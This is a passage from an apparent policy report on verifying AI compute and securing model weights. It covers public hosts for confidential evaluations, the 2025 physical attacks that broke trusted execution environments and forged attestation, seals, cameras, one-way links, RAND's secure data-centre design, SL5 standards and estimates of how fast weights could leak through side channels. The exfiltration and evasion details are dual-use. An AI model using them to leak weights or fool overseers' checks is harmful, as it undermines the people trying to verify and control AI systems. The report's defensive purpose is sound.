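A university or government institute could host the machine instead, but so could a rival cloud company. Microsoft hosted the 2024 pilot and was neither the developer nor the evaluator. Independence from the developer is therefore a fairly weak reason to build anything new. Using a public host would also still require trusting the companies that supply its chips, such as Intel and Nvidia.

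The better reason to use a public host is that it could let engineers from both sides inspect the machine. Before the test, they could open the server, look for devices hidden between the processor and its memory, record serial numbers and apply seals. Afterwards, they could check the seals and look for any component that had kept data. A customer who rents a confidential server has to take all this on trust, even though physical access is one of the main ways to defeat an enclave.

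A public host could also invite people to attack the arrangement and publish what they find, which a cloud company has little reason to do. A successful attack would be a useful result for a research institute. A spare server holding harmless data would be enough for a first attempt.

It could also offer enclaves from several chip makers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on more than one kind, so that each party can later choose which attestation to believe. Anyone faking a result would then have to compromise several systems, but the secrets would be at greater risk, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. If each of three enclaves had an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The parties could reduce this risk by using the real secrets in only one enclave and harmless data in the others, but they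 would then lose the cross-check on the real result.

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint research programme between a government department, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to protect model weights and other sensitive data. The programme is meant to secure AI systems generally, not to host evaluations for outsiders, but the same research could serve both purposes.

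### Objections to a public host

The most serious objection is that a public host is one more party to trust. Governments have their own reasons to want a powerful model, and a foreign developer might fear the host's intelligence agencies more than it fears a cloud company. The staff who make hands-on inspection possible would also be unusually well placed to attack the enclave. Even a specialised public institute may need to improve its own security. On 1 October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations of leading models, "and the work that remains".

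Developers may also refuse to send real weights. Google's trial is only modest evidence that they would agree, because Google used a small model and ran it in an enclave in its own cloud. Outsiders could submit questions, but the weights stayed in buildings Google controls. While evaluations remain voluntary, a developer that dislikes a public host can decline. A law requiring evaluations could change that, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might seriously weaken the models' security.

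### Using a stand-in model

Researchers could begin with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and let attackers try anything. They could also deliberately load altered software and count how often attestation detects it. An attack that reads an enclave's memory works the same way whatever the weights inside are worth, so a successful theft of the open-weight model would be strong evidence against the arrangement. A failed theft would be weaker evidence that the arrangement is secure, because a government with more time and money might succeed.

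An attacker who recognised the stand-in model, Llama-3.1-8B, could download it and claim to have stolen it. The researchers should first train the model a little further in private, so that only someone who had extracted the altered weights could produce them. They should write new questions for the same reason.

A stand-in can also give a realistic estimate of speed if it resembles the private model in size and design. GPT-2 does not resemble a leading model in either, so the 2024 pilot was useful mainly for its lessons about procedure. The pilot also did not reveal the problem that arose in 2026, when the evaluator could not fully inspect proprietary code, because everyone can read a public model's code and there is no secret architecture to protect. A trial with a stand-in can't show whether a company's lawyers would approve the arrangement, and Trask and colleagues now consider legal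 agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing speed.

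## Physical tampering and data-centre security measures

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that anyone with brief physical access to a server can defeat the trusted execution environments that private evaluations depend on. Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Jalen Chuang, Alex Seto and colleagues, was published shortly afterwards and described an attack that also worked on current Intel and AMD machines.

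### What failed, and what the vendors replied

Secrecy and attestation both failed. The researchers extracted private keys from software running inside the protected area. They also obtained a key that Intel's attestation relies on and used it to forge reports that passed the standard checks. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still got Intel's highest trust rating, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay whose author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses trusted execution environments (TEEs). SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that they also broke the attestation of Nvidia accelerators, because it relies on the processor's protection.

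According to the essay, the equipment costs about $1,000 and the attack requires about 15 minutes with the server. The researchers demonstrated the attack on test systems, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it against real targets.

AMD acknowledged the loss of confidentiality in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), but plans no fix because its product is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel gave the same reason in a notice also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. The researchers suggested changes to customers' software, but these would probably be expensive. No update can repair the memory encryption itself, so the affected hardware will remain vulnerable.

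The vendors' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, whose data is in a guarded building that few attackers could enter. It is much less reassuring for verification, where the party being checked owns the server.

### Evidence about who held the machine

An attestation is only as reliable as the evidence about who has held the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* separates three things that people often confuse: encrypting the data, measuring the software, and establishing who controls the hardware and whether anyone has tampered with it. Chip makers provide the first two, but until 2025 many users assumed that a valid attestation also implied the third.

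A report from one of Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines on Intel hardware confirms that the chip is genuine and the firmware is what Google intended, but not that the machine was in a Google building. Google publishes the firmware, so somebody could run it on a similar chip at home and get a report that looks the same. Microsoft adds a signature that ties the report to its own cloud, but customers cannot match the software underneath to its published source code.

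Intel has proposed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity, which invalidates statements about the old one. The tools for this were not yet available when the essay appeared. The scheme would help a customer who trusts a cloud company but worries about impostors. It would do little for a verifier who suspects the operator, because she needs an independent witness and the operator would be vouching for itself.

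The witness also has to start early. A stolen signing key keeps working after the thief leaves, so one lapse can make every later report from that machine untrustworthy, even if the server is sealed afterwards. The verifier would want an unbroken record that starts at the factory or at a reset she watched. If 15 minutes is enough for an attack, monthly inspections are far too infrequent.

Even perfect physical security would not stop a government from using its legal powers. The essay notes that in 2023 the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. It speculates that a similar demand could force a chip maker to hand over the keys of individual processors. Rival states would have to take this possibility seriously.

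### Seals and tamper-evident enclosures

Most data-centre security protects the owner from outsiders, but a verifier also needs protection from the owner, who has the keys to the building and employs the guards. The same equipment can often do both jobs. For example, a metal shield that stops a spy from picking up radio signals also stops a dishonest operator from sending them. For verification, though, it matters who installed the shield and who inspects it.

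A good seal has a pattern that nobody can reproduce. Cankaya suggests casting the electronics of a verifier's device in clear resin mixed with reflective particles. Inspectors record the position of every particle and later compare the resin with the record. To hide a cut through the resin, someone would have to put thousands of particles back in place. The method reveals tampering after the casting, but not a component altered in the factory.

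A tamper-evident enclosure applies the same idea to a whole server or part of a chip. The hardest places to protect are those where data has to be unencrypted while the chip works on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft for systems that must withstand attacks by the most capable governments. It calls for tamper protection around an accelerator's computing cores and memory. It also notes that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depends on the ordinary processor's trusted execution environment, which failed in 2025.

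In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya relies mainly on guards, cameras and inspections, with seals as a useful extra layer. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable attacker who tampers with unguarded hardware will leave a trace.

Seals are cheap to test. A red team could open some servers, leave others alone, and ask inspectors to find the opened ones. The test would need a fair number of servers, because even if the inspectors found all 30 opened servers, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The test would also have to include servers that technicians had repaired in the normal way. Large data centres replace parts all the time, and if every repair breaks a seal, a broken seal soon stops being useful evidence of tampering.

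### Cameras and entry logs

In the 2025 talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed that data centres combine chip attestation with physical evidence. Outsiders would have access to tamper-evident cameras and could verify the entry system's log. A company could then show continuously that it was following its security rules.

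Aarne does not specify a mechanism, but commitments would work well for this. Each camera and door would sign its records, and the operator would keep the footage on site and send the verifier a hash of the records every few minutes. If a server went offline for 20 minutes while someone was in the aisle, the verifier could ask for that part of the recording and check it against the hashes.

A signature shows which camera made a recording, but not that the scene in front of it was real. An operator might put a screen in front of the lens, or bring in a server through a wall that no camera covers. The verifier could have cameras film each other, or switch the room's lights on and off in a random pattern that must appear in the footage. A red team with a cage and a couple of cameras could test how well these measures work.

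Aarne says that many of the parts already exist but that the complete system still needs research and, above all, standards. Regulators can't require "verifiable physical security", and countries can't agree on it, until someone defines it precisely.

### One-way links and fewer connections

A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. In a simple optical version, one end has a light source but no detector, and the other has a detector but no light source. Hacking the software at either end therefore cannot make the link carry data backwards. Because the receiver can't send a request for lost data over the link, the sender has to include enough extra data to correct errors.

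An incoming diode lets users send questions to a protected model without giving the model's weights a way out. But the users also want answers, and those have to leave through a second link, which could carry the weights as well. A limit on that link's speed would slow the theft. Suppose the owner wants the removal of a one-terabyte model, which is 8 × 10^12 bits, to take at least a year:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds = about 254,000 bits per second

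If each token takes 16 bits, the link can carry about 16,000 tokens per second. In their study of the fingerprinting device, Cankaya and colleagues assumed that each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the link can carry the output of only eight accelerators. This would be enough for an emergency service or a small team of analysts, but not for a company with millions of customers.

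Thiergart and colleagues use a limit of this kind. Their network has no connection to the outside world, and it holds the weights in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. These enclaves run only software that the organisation has tested and signed. A physical limit on data transfer speed at the edge of each enclave is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other protection fails. Somebody has to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

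Removing a connection is more reliable than guarding it, but data centres have many easily overlooked connections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) draws attention to the separate management network that technicians use to restart servers and update firmware. An intruder on this network could spread across the whole cluster. Operators can't unplug it because they need it to keep thousands of machines running, so the foundation recommends isolating it and restricting access as tightly as possible.

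### RAND's secure inference data centre

Comer and Young (2026), researchers at RAND, a US research institute, take this approach much further in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation in March. They started with the losses a data centre must prevent, listed the steps it has to perform, and cut every step and feature it could do without. The result is a custom system whose software never changes. It has no networking, takes in few physical supplies, has hardly any staff on site, and may be available only some of the time. Comer and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

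RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a strategy for data centres that would run finished models and protect them from the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into strict partitions, so an intruder in one part does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes make traffic between parts one-way. The rules for passing data across the boundaries are formally verified, meaning that engineers have mathematically proved that they have the required properties. Keeping every component minimal makes such proofs more practical.

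A formal proof covers only the design and the assumptions that engineers write down. It can show that a protocol never releases a certain kind of data, but not that the factory built the chip correctly or that nobody has since replaced it. RAND's partitions and proofs therefore depend on physical security.

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not be much use for training, when developers constantly change their software.

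RAND says such data centres can be built today with proven technologies, and then recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping. The claim is about the components, and it is plausible because data diodes and formal proofs are mature. But proven components can still fail at the interfaces between them, and only a prototype would show how often operators had to break their own rules to keep the data centre running.

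The fixed software is probably the most attractive feature for a verifier, since it would leave fewer legitimate activities to tell apart from cheating. It would also be the biggest obstacle to experiments, because adding an untested instrument to a finished building of this kind would undermine its security. Researchers would need to try their instruments in the prototype.

### Standards for the highest security level

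In 2024, RAND researchers also listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels for AI companies, a scale that much of this work uses. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. Thiergart and colleagues picture such an operation as about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and government specialists to reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The institute says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on present trends companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding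 to.

The task force's main result so far is the preliminary draft of March 2026, which concentrates on measures that companies can't add quickly, such as the building's construction and security features that chip makers need years to design. For the building, it adapts the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Entrances have two sets of doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee, and servers that process the protected models stand in shielded racks. Only people with the highest level of vetting may enter unescorted, and they have to work in pairs.

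In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link would be safe from a hostile state. Security chiefs from leading AI companies, including OpenAI's, contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Other standards are further along but less ambitious. The Foundation for American Innovation compared several widely used ones, including SOC 2, with the needs of AI training. It found that they were not designed for this purpose and that, outside classified sites, they rarely recommend enough protection against radio and other emissions. In June 2026 the European standards body ETSI published a specification for AI computing platforms, summarised in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data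 centers and cloud platforms* (2026). The specification covers secure boot, protected logs and the separation of customers who share an accelerator. These measures would all help against a remote intruder, but they are mostly software and chip features and would not stop someone who could enter the building.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that was open for public comment until 25 September, examines threats to the computing environment. It leaves the building, its perimeter, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative, although those are the parts that would provide evidence of custody.

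None of this work is mainly designed to check the owner. A company could meet every requirement in the SL5 draft and still run a secret training job, and the thick walls and small staff would make the job easier to hide. Strict entry rules would also make it harder for an outside researcher to get in. Regulators may one day want to install taps or sensors in such buildings, and reserving space and cable routes now, while the standard is still a draft, would be much cheaper than adding them later.

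### Shielding and power filters

Information can still leak through side channels after a data centre's official connections are closed. Cankaya surveyed these channels in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), based on three weeks of research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Information could leave a rack by radio, as sound in the air, as vibration in metal, along a power cable or through the cooling water. Some of these routes are surprisingly fast. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. In another, purpose-built devices sent 17 million bits per second through six centimetres of steel.

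Blocking every leak would be extremely expensive, so Cankaya aims to keep the total down to a few thousand bits per second. He relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate *C* at which a channel can carry information:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *B* is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies available), *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. A defender can weaken the signal with shielding and filters, or add noise. To limit a channel with a billion hertz of bandwidth to 1,000 bits per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some commercial shielded enclosures can weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but an AI rack needs large openings for air, power and cables, which let signals out.

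Cankaya therefore combines several cheaper measures around a group of eight racks. A sheet-metal enclosure surrounds the group, and everything that enters it passes through a duct with at least two right-angle bends. A jammer inside produces random radio noise. The verifier knows the noise pattern and can subtract it to listen for hidden signals, but the operator can't. Rubber mounts and gaps between racks stop vibrations, and the cooling water falls through open air in a transparent tank, which breaks the path for sound and electricity. A tempered-glass plate under each rack would shatter if someone tunnelled under the building and drilled upwards.

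Power cables are harder to deal with because commercial filters block high frequencies but have to let low ones through along with the current. Cankaya estimates that each filtered cable could still carry between 10,000 and 67,000 bits per second. A group of racks with 64 cables could then carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in between three weeks and five months. Adding noise that only the verifier can subtract should reduce each cable to tens of bits per second.

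At a total of 1,000 bits per second, the same model would take far longer:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years

In Cankaya's example, a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak at 5,000 bits per second. A 500-character note explaining a new training trick contains about 4,000 bits and would leak in four seconds, and a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. Shielding to this standard can therefore protect a large model but not short secrets, so a company worried about its trade secrets would need much stricter protection or would have to search for the transmitter.

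The 250-year figure also assumes a single leak. Each enclosure surrounds eight racks, or 576 accelerators in the Nvidia system Cankaya uses as an example. A cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 350 such groups. If every group leaked a different part of the model at 1,000 bits per second, the whole model would leak in about nine months. But the operator would have to hide a transmitter in every group, and each one would give inspectors another chance to detect the leak. The official cable could be a bigger problem, because shielding has no effect on data hidden in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that up to 40 million bits per second could leak this way.

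### What the shielding would cost

MIRI estimates a cost of $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth about $32 million, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of their value. The range is wide because suppliers mostly build power filters to order, and nobody knows what the price would be in large numbers. The estimate assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide, so a researcher equipping a single group of racks would probably pay more.

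It also leaves out guards and inspections, which could easily cost more than the equipment. At the estimated prices, shielding all 350 groups would cost about $12 million to $52 million. Each inspection that took apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy $40 million worth of hardware. By the usual sampling formula, such an inspection would have a 65% chance of finding a transmitter if a tenth of the racks contained them, but only about a 10% chance if one in a hundred did.

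Cankaya argues that this may be enough, because a state that has signed an agreement wants to avoid being caught even once. Ordinary security, by contrast, fails if a single theft succeeds. The argument is sound as long as getting caught has serious consequences. If the other side would rather overlook a violation than lose the agreement, a 10% risk of being caught might not deter anybody.

The costs and leakage rates are estimates based on published research and physics. Cankaya expects the parties to an agreement to build a prototype and let a red team attack it before they trust the design. He leaves aside whether jamming would be legal, though the metal enclosure should keep most of the noise inside.

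### What a few racks can show

Researchers could try most of these measures on a small scale, but not the protection of the site as a whole.

| Measure | What a few racks can show | What needs a whole building | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and enclosures | How often inspectors notice that someone has opened a server | Whether seals stay useful through thousands of repairs | Proposals; detection rate for AI servers unknown |
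| Cameras and entry logs | Whether a red team can fake footage or enter a cage unrecorded | Coverage of every door, delivery and shift | Separate parts exist; combined system needs research and standards |
| One-way links | Whether a model can do useful work over them | Whether another connection bypasses them | Proven technology, according to RAND |
| Shielding, filters and jamming | How much leaks from one group of racks | Combined leaks from many groups, and shared power and cooling | Design and cost estimate; no prototype |
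| Removing connections | Which functions a cluster can do without | Management, power and cooling systems that serve the whole site | Design by RAND, ready for prototyping |
| Guards and staff vetting | Very little | Almost everything | Familiar from classified sites; private vetting may be inadequate |

A small trial of Cankaya's shielding would be especially informative, because his basic unit is only eight racks. Researchers could even begin with one rack. They would place a transmitter inside, measure how much of its signal escapes, and then add the protective layers one at a time to learn which are worth the money. The first tests would not involve any AI work, so cheap servers would be enough. Later tests would need real accelerators, to find out whether the enclosure overheats them and how much signal they leak without a hidden transmitter.

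### Whether to publish failures

Publishing a successful attack helps everyone who relies on the same equipment. The WireTap researchers advised networks to stop accepting strangers' machines as trusted, which few operators would have considered without proof of the danger. Open testing also makes it harder for a state to prepare a successful attack by practising on replicas in secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that such a state would need to find a flaw that all the public red teams had missed, and get past every layer of protection at once.

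Physical weaknesses take longer to fix than software. SemiAnalysis gave cloud providers 90 days to deal with its findings, which is long enough to update a driver but not to replace a processor in every server or rebuild the shielding around hundreds of racks. A detailed report published before that work was finished would show thieves how to exploit the weaknesses. Some defences also depend on secrecy. Cankaya proposes not telling operators exactly how sensitive the verifier's sensors are, because a cheat who doesn't know has to assume they are very sensitive. A published trial that measured the sensitivity would remove that uncertainty.

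The researchers can reduce the danger by attacking spare equipment that doesn't exactly match any working site's, and by publishing in stages. The first report would state which guarantee failed, what the equipment cost, how long the attackers needed with the machine and how often they succeeded. That is enough for a regulator to stop relying on a bad seal. The researchers would give the method to manufacturers and affected operators, and publish it once the equipment had been repaired or replaced. If the equipment can't be repaired, as with the processors in 2025, the researchers and their host should agree before the trial starts on who decides how long to wait, because a host whose security has just failed will be tempted to call every detail sensitive.

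## What public clusters allow and what they could host

Governments have bought many accelerators for researchers in recent years, and the resulting public clusters are an obvious place to test verification instruments. One early argument for public computing was that it would let outsiders check AI companies' claims. But its proponents wanted computing time, which is what the programmes grant.

### Public computing as a way to check claims

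US defence agencies paid for many of the first supercomputers, according to *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation (Davies and Vipra, 2025). National laboratories later used such machines to model the climate and nuclear weapons, but neither the funding nor this work had much to do with checking companies.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that governments spend substantially more on computing for academic researchers, who could then check AI companies' claims. Academics have no financial stake in those claims but often lack the computers to test them. With more computing, they could build open alternatives to commercial models, run copies of a model locally to find faults that remote testing misses, and use AI systems to test other AI systems. They could also repeat a training run to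 see whether it needed as much computing as the company said.

They thought governments could either give researchers credits for commercial clouds or build their own machines. Either works for a researcher who only needs computing time. Credits don't help with hands-on work, because commercial providers keep outsiders away from the hardware. With a public machine, a public body decides who may enter.

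On hardware, Brundage and colleagues recommend better security features in accelerators, detailed accounts of the computing that AI companies use, and the extra funding. They do not ask for hands-on access, but they describe ways for a cloud customer to check a computation without physical access to the machine.

In 2025, Reuel and colleagues listed providing computing power as an open problem in AI governance. They cite conflicting evidence on how serious the shortage is. One survey found that most academics did not consider computing power their main constraint, while other studies found that the shortage keeps academics out of the most advanced research. Under this heading they list four problems, none of which involves entering a machine room: sharing time fairly, limiting the environmental impact, making software work on different machines, and ensuring that people use public computers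 for the purposes they stated.

The last problem gives public hosts their own reason to be interested in verification instruments. A host has to find out whether a project is doing the work it applied to do, preferably without reading the researchers' data. A power probe that can distinguish training from other work might help with that, so a trial could be useful to the host as well as to its guests.

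### What current programmes offer

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of two machines. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an accelerator with an ordinary processor. Zenith at the University of Cambridge uses AMD accelerators. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, describes the Gateway access route in its guidance, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Through this route, UK-based researchers from universities, companies and other organisations can apply for up to 10,000 GPU hours on either machine, to use within three months.

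Neither this guidance nor the government's overview, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, mentions attaching equipment, changing firmware or entering the machine room. The omission is not a ban, and applicants receive the full terms only with the offer letter. On the application form, researchers give the machine they want to use and the members of their team, so anyone who wanted to attach a device would have to raise this with staff separately.

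Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) explain in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* that users' programs on Isambard-AI run at bare-metal speed, because the usual virtual machines do not suit jobs that span thousands of chips. But users do not control the servers directly. They log in through a guarded entry point and submit jobs to a scheduler. Only administrators can reach the management network, using separate accounts and permissions that expire, so users would presumably need their help to change a server's firmware.

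The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, where researchers try out new hardware and software on experimental systems ranging from a single processor to hundreds of servers. DOE lists chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, as well as less common designs, such as Cerebras processors the size of a whole silicon wafer and chips that imitate the brain. Argonne National Laboratory has one of the department's largest AI machines, Aurora, which uses Intel accelerators. Some testbeds are open to outside researchers through the host laboratory, and others only through joint projects with agencies, universities or companies. The department's overview gives no standard allocation and does not mention visitors' equipment.

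CloudLab, which the US National Science Foundation supports, gives users far more control. It has almost 1,000 machines in Utah, Wisconsin and South Carolina, and researchers can replace nearly all the software on the ones they reserve, including the layers that manage storage and networks. In August 2024 it added two servers with Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. A researcher could use CloudLab to rehearse the basic demonstration of Cankaya and colleagues' fingerprinting device, with an ordinary machine standing in for the device. This would test the software but not the optical splitters or the seals, because she would still be working remotely.

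| Programme | Hardware and size | Who may apply | What users get | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips at Bristol; AMD MI355X accelerators at Cambridge, eight per server | UK-based researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU hours in three months through the Gateway route | Application guidance does not mention it |
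| DOE AI testbeds (US) | Many kinds of chip at seven laboratories; one processor to hundreds of servers | Outside researchers at some testbeds, partners in joint projects at others | Depends on the laboratory | Overview does not mention it |
| CloudLab (US) | Almost 1,000 machines at three sites, including two Grace Hopper servers | Researchers and educators, mostly in the US | Whole machines, with control of nearly all the software | Control is remote |

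Two other large programmes allot time in a similar way. Davies and Vipra class the US National AI Research Resource, like the AIRR, as public computing built for AI, and say its pilot aims to give US researchers world-class machines. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which began in 2018, lets researchers use supercomputers in other European countries. To attach an instrument, a researcher with an award from such a programme would probably need separate permission from the centre that houses the machine.

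Davies and Vipra also describe schemes, such as one in India, that give researchers vouchers for commercial clouds. These schemes count as public computing, but no public body controls the data centres.

### A month on sixteen accelerators

A trial using 16 accelerators for 30 days, the same size as in the earlier estimate of a commercial provider's costs, would need 11,520 accelerator-hours. The Gateway limit was still 10,000 when UKRI last updated its guidance on 15 October 2026, so an award at that limit would run out after 26 days.

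She can ask for one 50% top-up, which would bring her total to 15,000 hours, easily enough for the trial. But she can apply only after using more than 90% of the original award. With 16 accelerators running constantly, she passes 9,000 hours after about 23 days and reaches 10,000 about two and a half days later. If approval takes longer than that, her machines stop mid-experiment.

The other routes suit her less well. According to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, the Rapid Access route gives small and medium-sized UK companies up to 20,000 hours to develop AI products. The next largest route open to a university researcher starts at 50,000 hours and supports AI in priority sciences, such as nuclear fusion and medical research, but verification is not listed among them. The *AI Open Access call* closed on 17 July 2026.

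Sixteen accelerators are a tiny part of Isambard-AI:

16 ÷ 5,448 = 0.29%

Her electricity use would also be small. Alam and colleagues put the machine's power at under 5 megawatts, so her share for the month would be at most about 10,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a few British homes use in a year.

On Zenith, 16 accelerators would be two servers. Zenith's total size is less clear, but TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, lists a Cambridge machine with the same chips and 156,672 cores. If the ranking counts each of an accelerator's 256 computing units as a core, as it usually does, the machine has exactly 72 servers, or 576 accelerators, and 16 would be 2.8% of the total.

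Getting enough computing time is therefore a fairly small problem, but the timetable may be a bigger one. UKRI chooses partly at random among suitable applications and gives priority to people who have not used the machines before. A researcher can't postpone the start of an award, so if her device arrives six weeks late, she loses half of her three months.

Public machines could also support much larger trials. The biggest award in the July call was 1.4 million hours, equivalent to running all of Isambard-AI for almost 11 days. That would be enough to try an instrument on thousands of accelerators working together, though still far fewer than 100,000.

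### The case for a public host

The first advantage of a public host is that public research centres exist partly to support work that companies neglect. Some also have duties close to verification. Isambard-AI has to support the AI Security Institute's work as well as academic research. DOE already uses its testbeds to red-team AI models and lends computing to other government agencies for similar work.

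The department also studies privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people process data without exposing it. Its laboratories can hold sensitive data and test these methods on real and synthetic data. The department has set up a network of researchers in this field with the National Science Foundation. It also planned to develop and evaluate the methods with the US AI Safety Institute and to write guidance on their use. These plans may be out of date, since the government renamed that institute in 2025 and the department's page is undated. But a laboratory with this experience would be well suited to testing enclaves for private evaluations.

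Public hosts also usually want users to publish. Researchers have written hundreds of papers using CloudLab, and the DOE has released more than three million reports, papers and other research outputs.

Staff experience may matter even more, because a visiting researcher would need months to learn what the staff already know. Staff at DOE laboratories regularly install unfamiliar machines and work out why they fail. The Isambard team at Bristol divided its machine into separate security zones and knows which cables connect them.

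Finally, a university or national laboratory normally has no commercial model that competes with the one under test, so it can let evaluators in without worrying about its trade secrets, and it does not gain if the developer fails.

### Reasons a public host might refuse

Computing time given to an experimental instrument on a public machine is unavailable to the machine's other users. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that 43 UK universities had run 414 projects on the AIRR by the time of its first official evaluation. Capacity then met demand, but the evaluators saw signs that it was becoming a constraint, partly because a government venture fund had begun giving computing time to start-ups.

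Forecasts of future demand are doubtful, but even more worrying. Salmon cites an estimate that UK users need 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year now and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. According to the same research, national programmes meet about 15% of current advanced demand. That would be at least 5 billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public machine, can supply only about 48 million a year. Either the 15% does not refer to hours or the estimate of demand is much too high. There may still be a real shortage, but a far smaller one than these figures suggest.

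Suppliers could object too. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE are all partners in the AIRR, and AMD has announced a joint AI laboratory with Dell and the University of Cambridge. Apart from any worries about warranties, Cambridge would be in an awkward position if a red team on its premises broke the security of AMD's chips, as other researchers did in 2025. Although the university has no AI product to protect, it would like to keep AMD as a partner. Davies and Vipra recommend insulating public computing strategies from industry lobbying, and a host could apply the same principle by agreeing with suppliers in advance that they can't block publication.

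Security rules are another obstacle. According to Alam and colleagues, Isambard-AI has to comply with a framework from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and an outside company monitors it for threats around the clock. Staff would have to explain a new device on the network to both. The machine can handle government information only at the "Official" level, the lowest of the UK's three classifications, so it is unsuitable for a model that a foreign state badly wants to steal.

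DOE laboratories can handle classified data, but their visitors may find it correspondingly harder to enter some rooms and publish what they learn there.

The most basic objection is that governments have an interest in the result. The UK government pays for the AIRR, invests in AI companies and helps decide which projects get computing time. It might also one day sign an agreement that relies on these instruments. A government could prefer a weak instrument if it expects to be inspected, or exaggerate how well its instrument works if it expects to inspect others. The DOE calls its testbeds "a neutral platform". That may be fair between two American companies, but China would be unlikely to accept that description from a department that maintains US nuclear weapons. For an international agreement, similar trials in several countries, with published methods, would be much more convincing than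 one trial at a trusted laboratory.

### Four ways to host a trial

A public host could fit an instrument to its existing machine, set some equipment aside, use machines that are not in service, or build a new cluster for the purpose.

| Option | Cost | Realism | Risk to other users | What researchers could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff fit the researchers' device | Low: mainly staff time | High: real jobs from many users | Highest, especially from devices on shared cables | Receive readings and perhaps watch the installation |
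| Set aside a separate rack | Moderate: lost computing time and restoration | Good hardware, but fewer kinds of work | Low if staff isolate the network | Attach, open and test equipment under supervision |
| Use retired or not-yet-commissioned machines | Moderate: power, space and repairs, or a delayed launch | Old machines may differ from current ones; new ones have few users | Very low for old machines; a delay for new ones | Almost anything on old machines; less on new ones |
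| Build a dedicated test cluster | High | Depends on its size and users | Almost none | Almost anything, repeatedly |

The host's own staff could start by fitting a power probe. The probe would not copy anyone's data, and staff could check its readings against the machine's normal job records. Unlike the single-chip experiments so far, the trial would cover a changing mix of jobs that were not designed for it. Davies and Vipra recommend exploring conditions on the use of public computing, and a host could make consent to such a probe one of those conditions.

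A network tap is riskier because a faulty one could stop the whole machine. A stoppage of a little over two hours would waste as many accelerator-hours as the month-long trial on 16 accelerators would use. Staff could reduce this risk by using a passive splitter, installing it during planned maintenance and keeping a spare cable ready. A neighbouring building could be a convenient place for the tap, since the fibres that connect Isambard-AI to the outside world run through a separate set of services there. Isambard-AI also encrypts the data that flows through it, so the operator would need to keep the keys for any later check.

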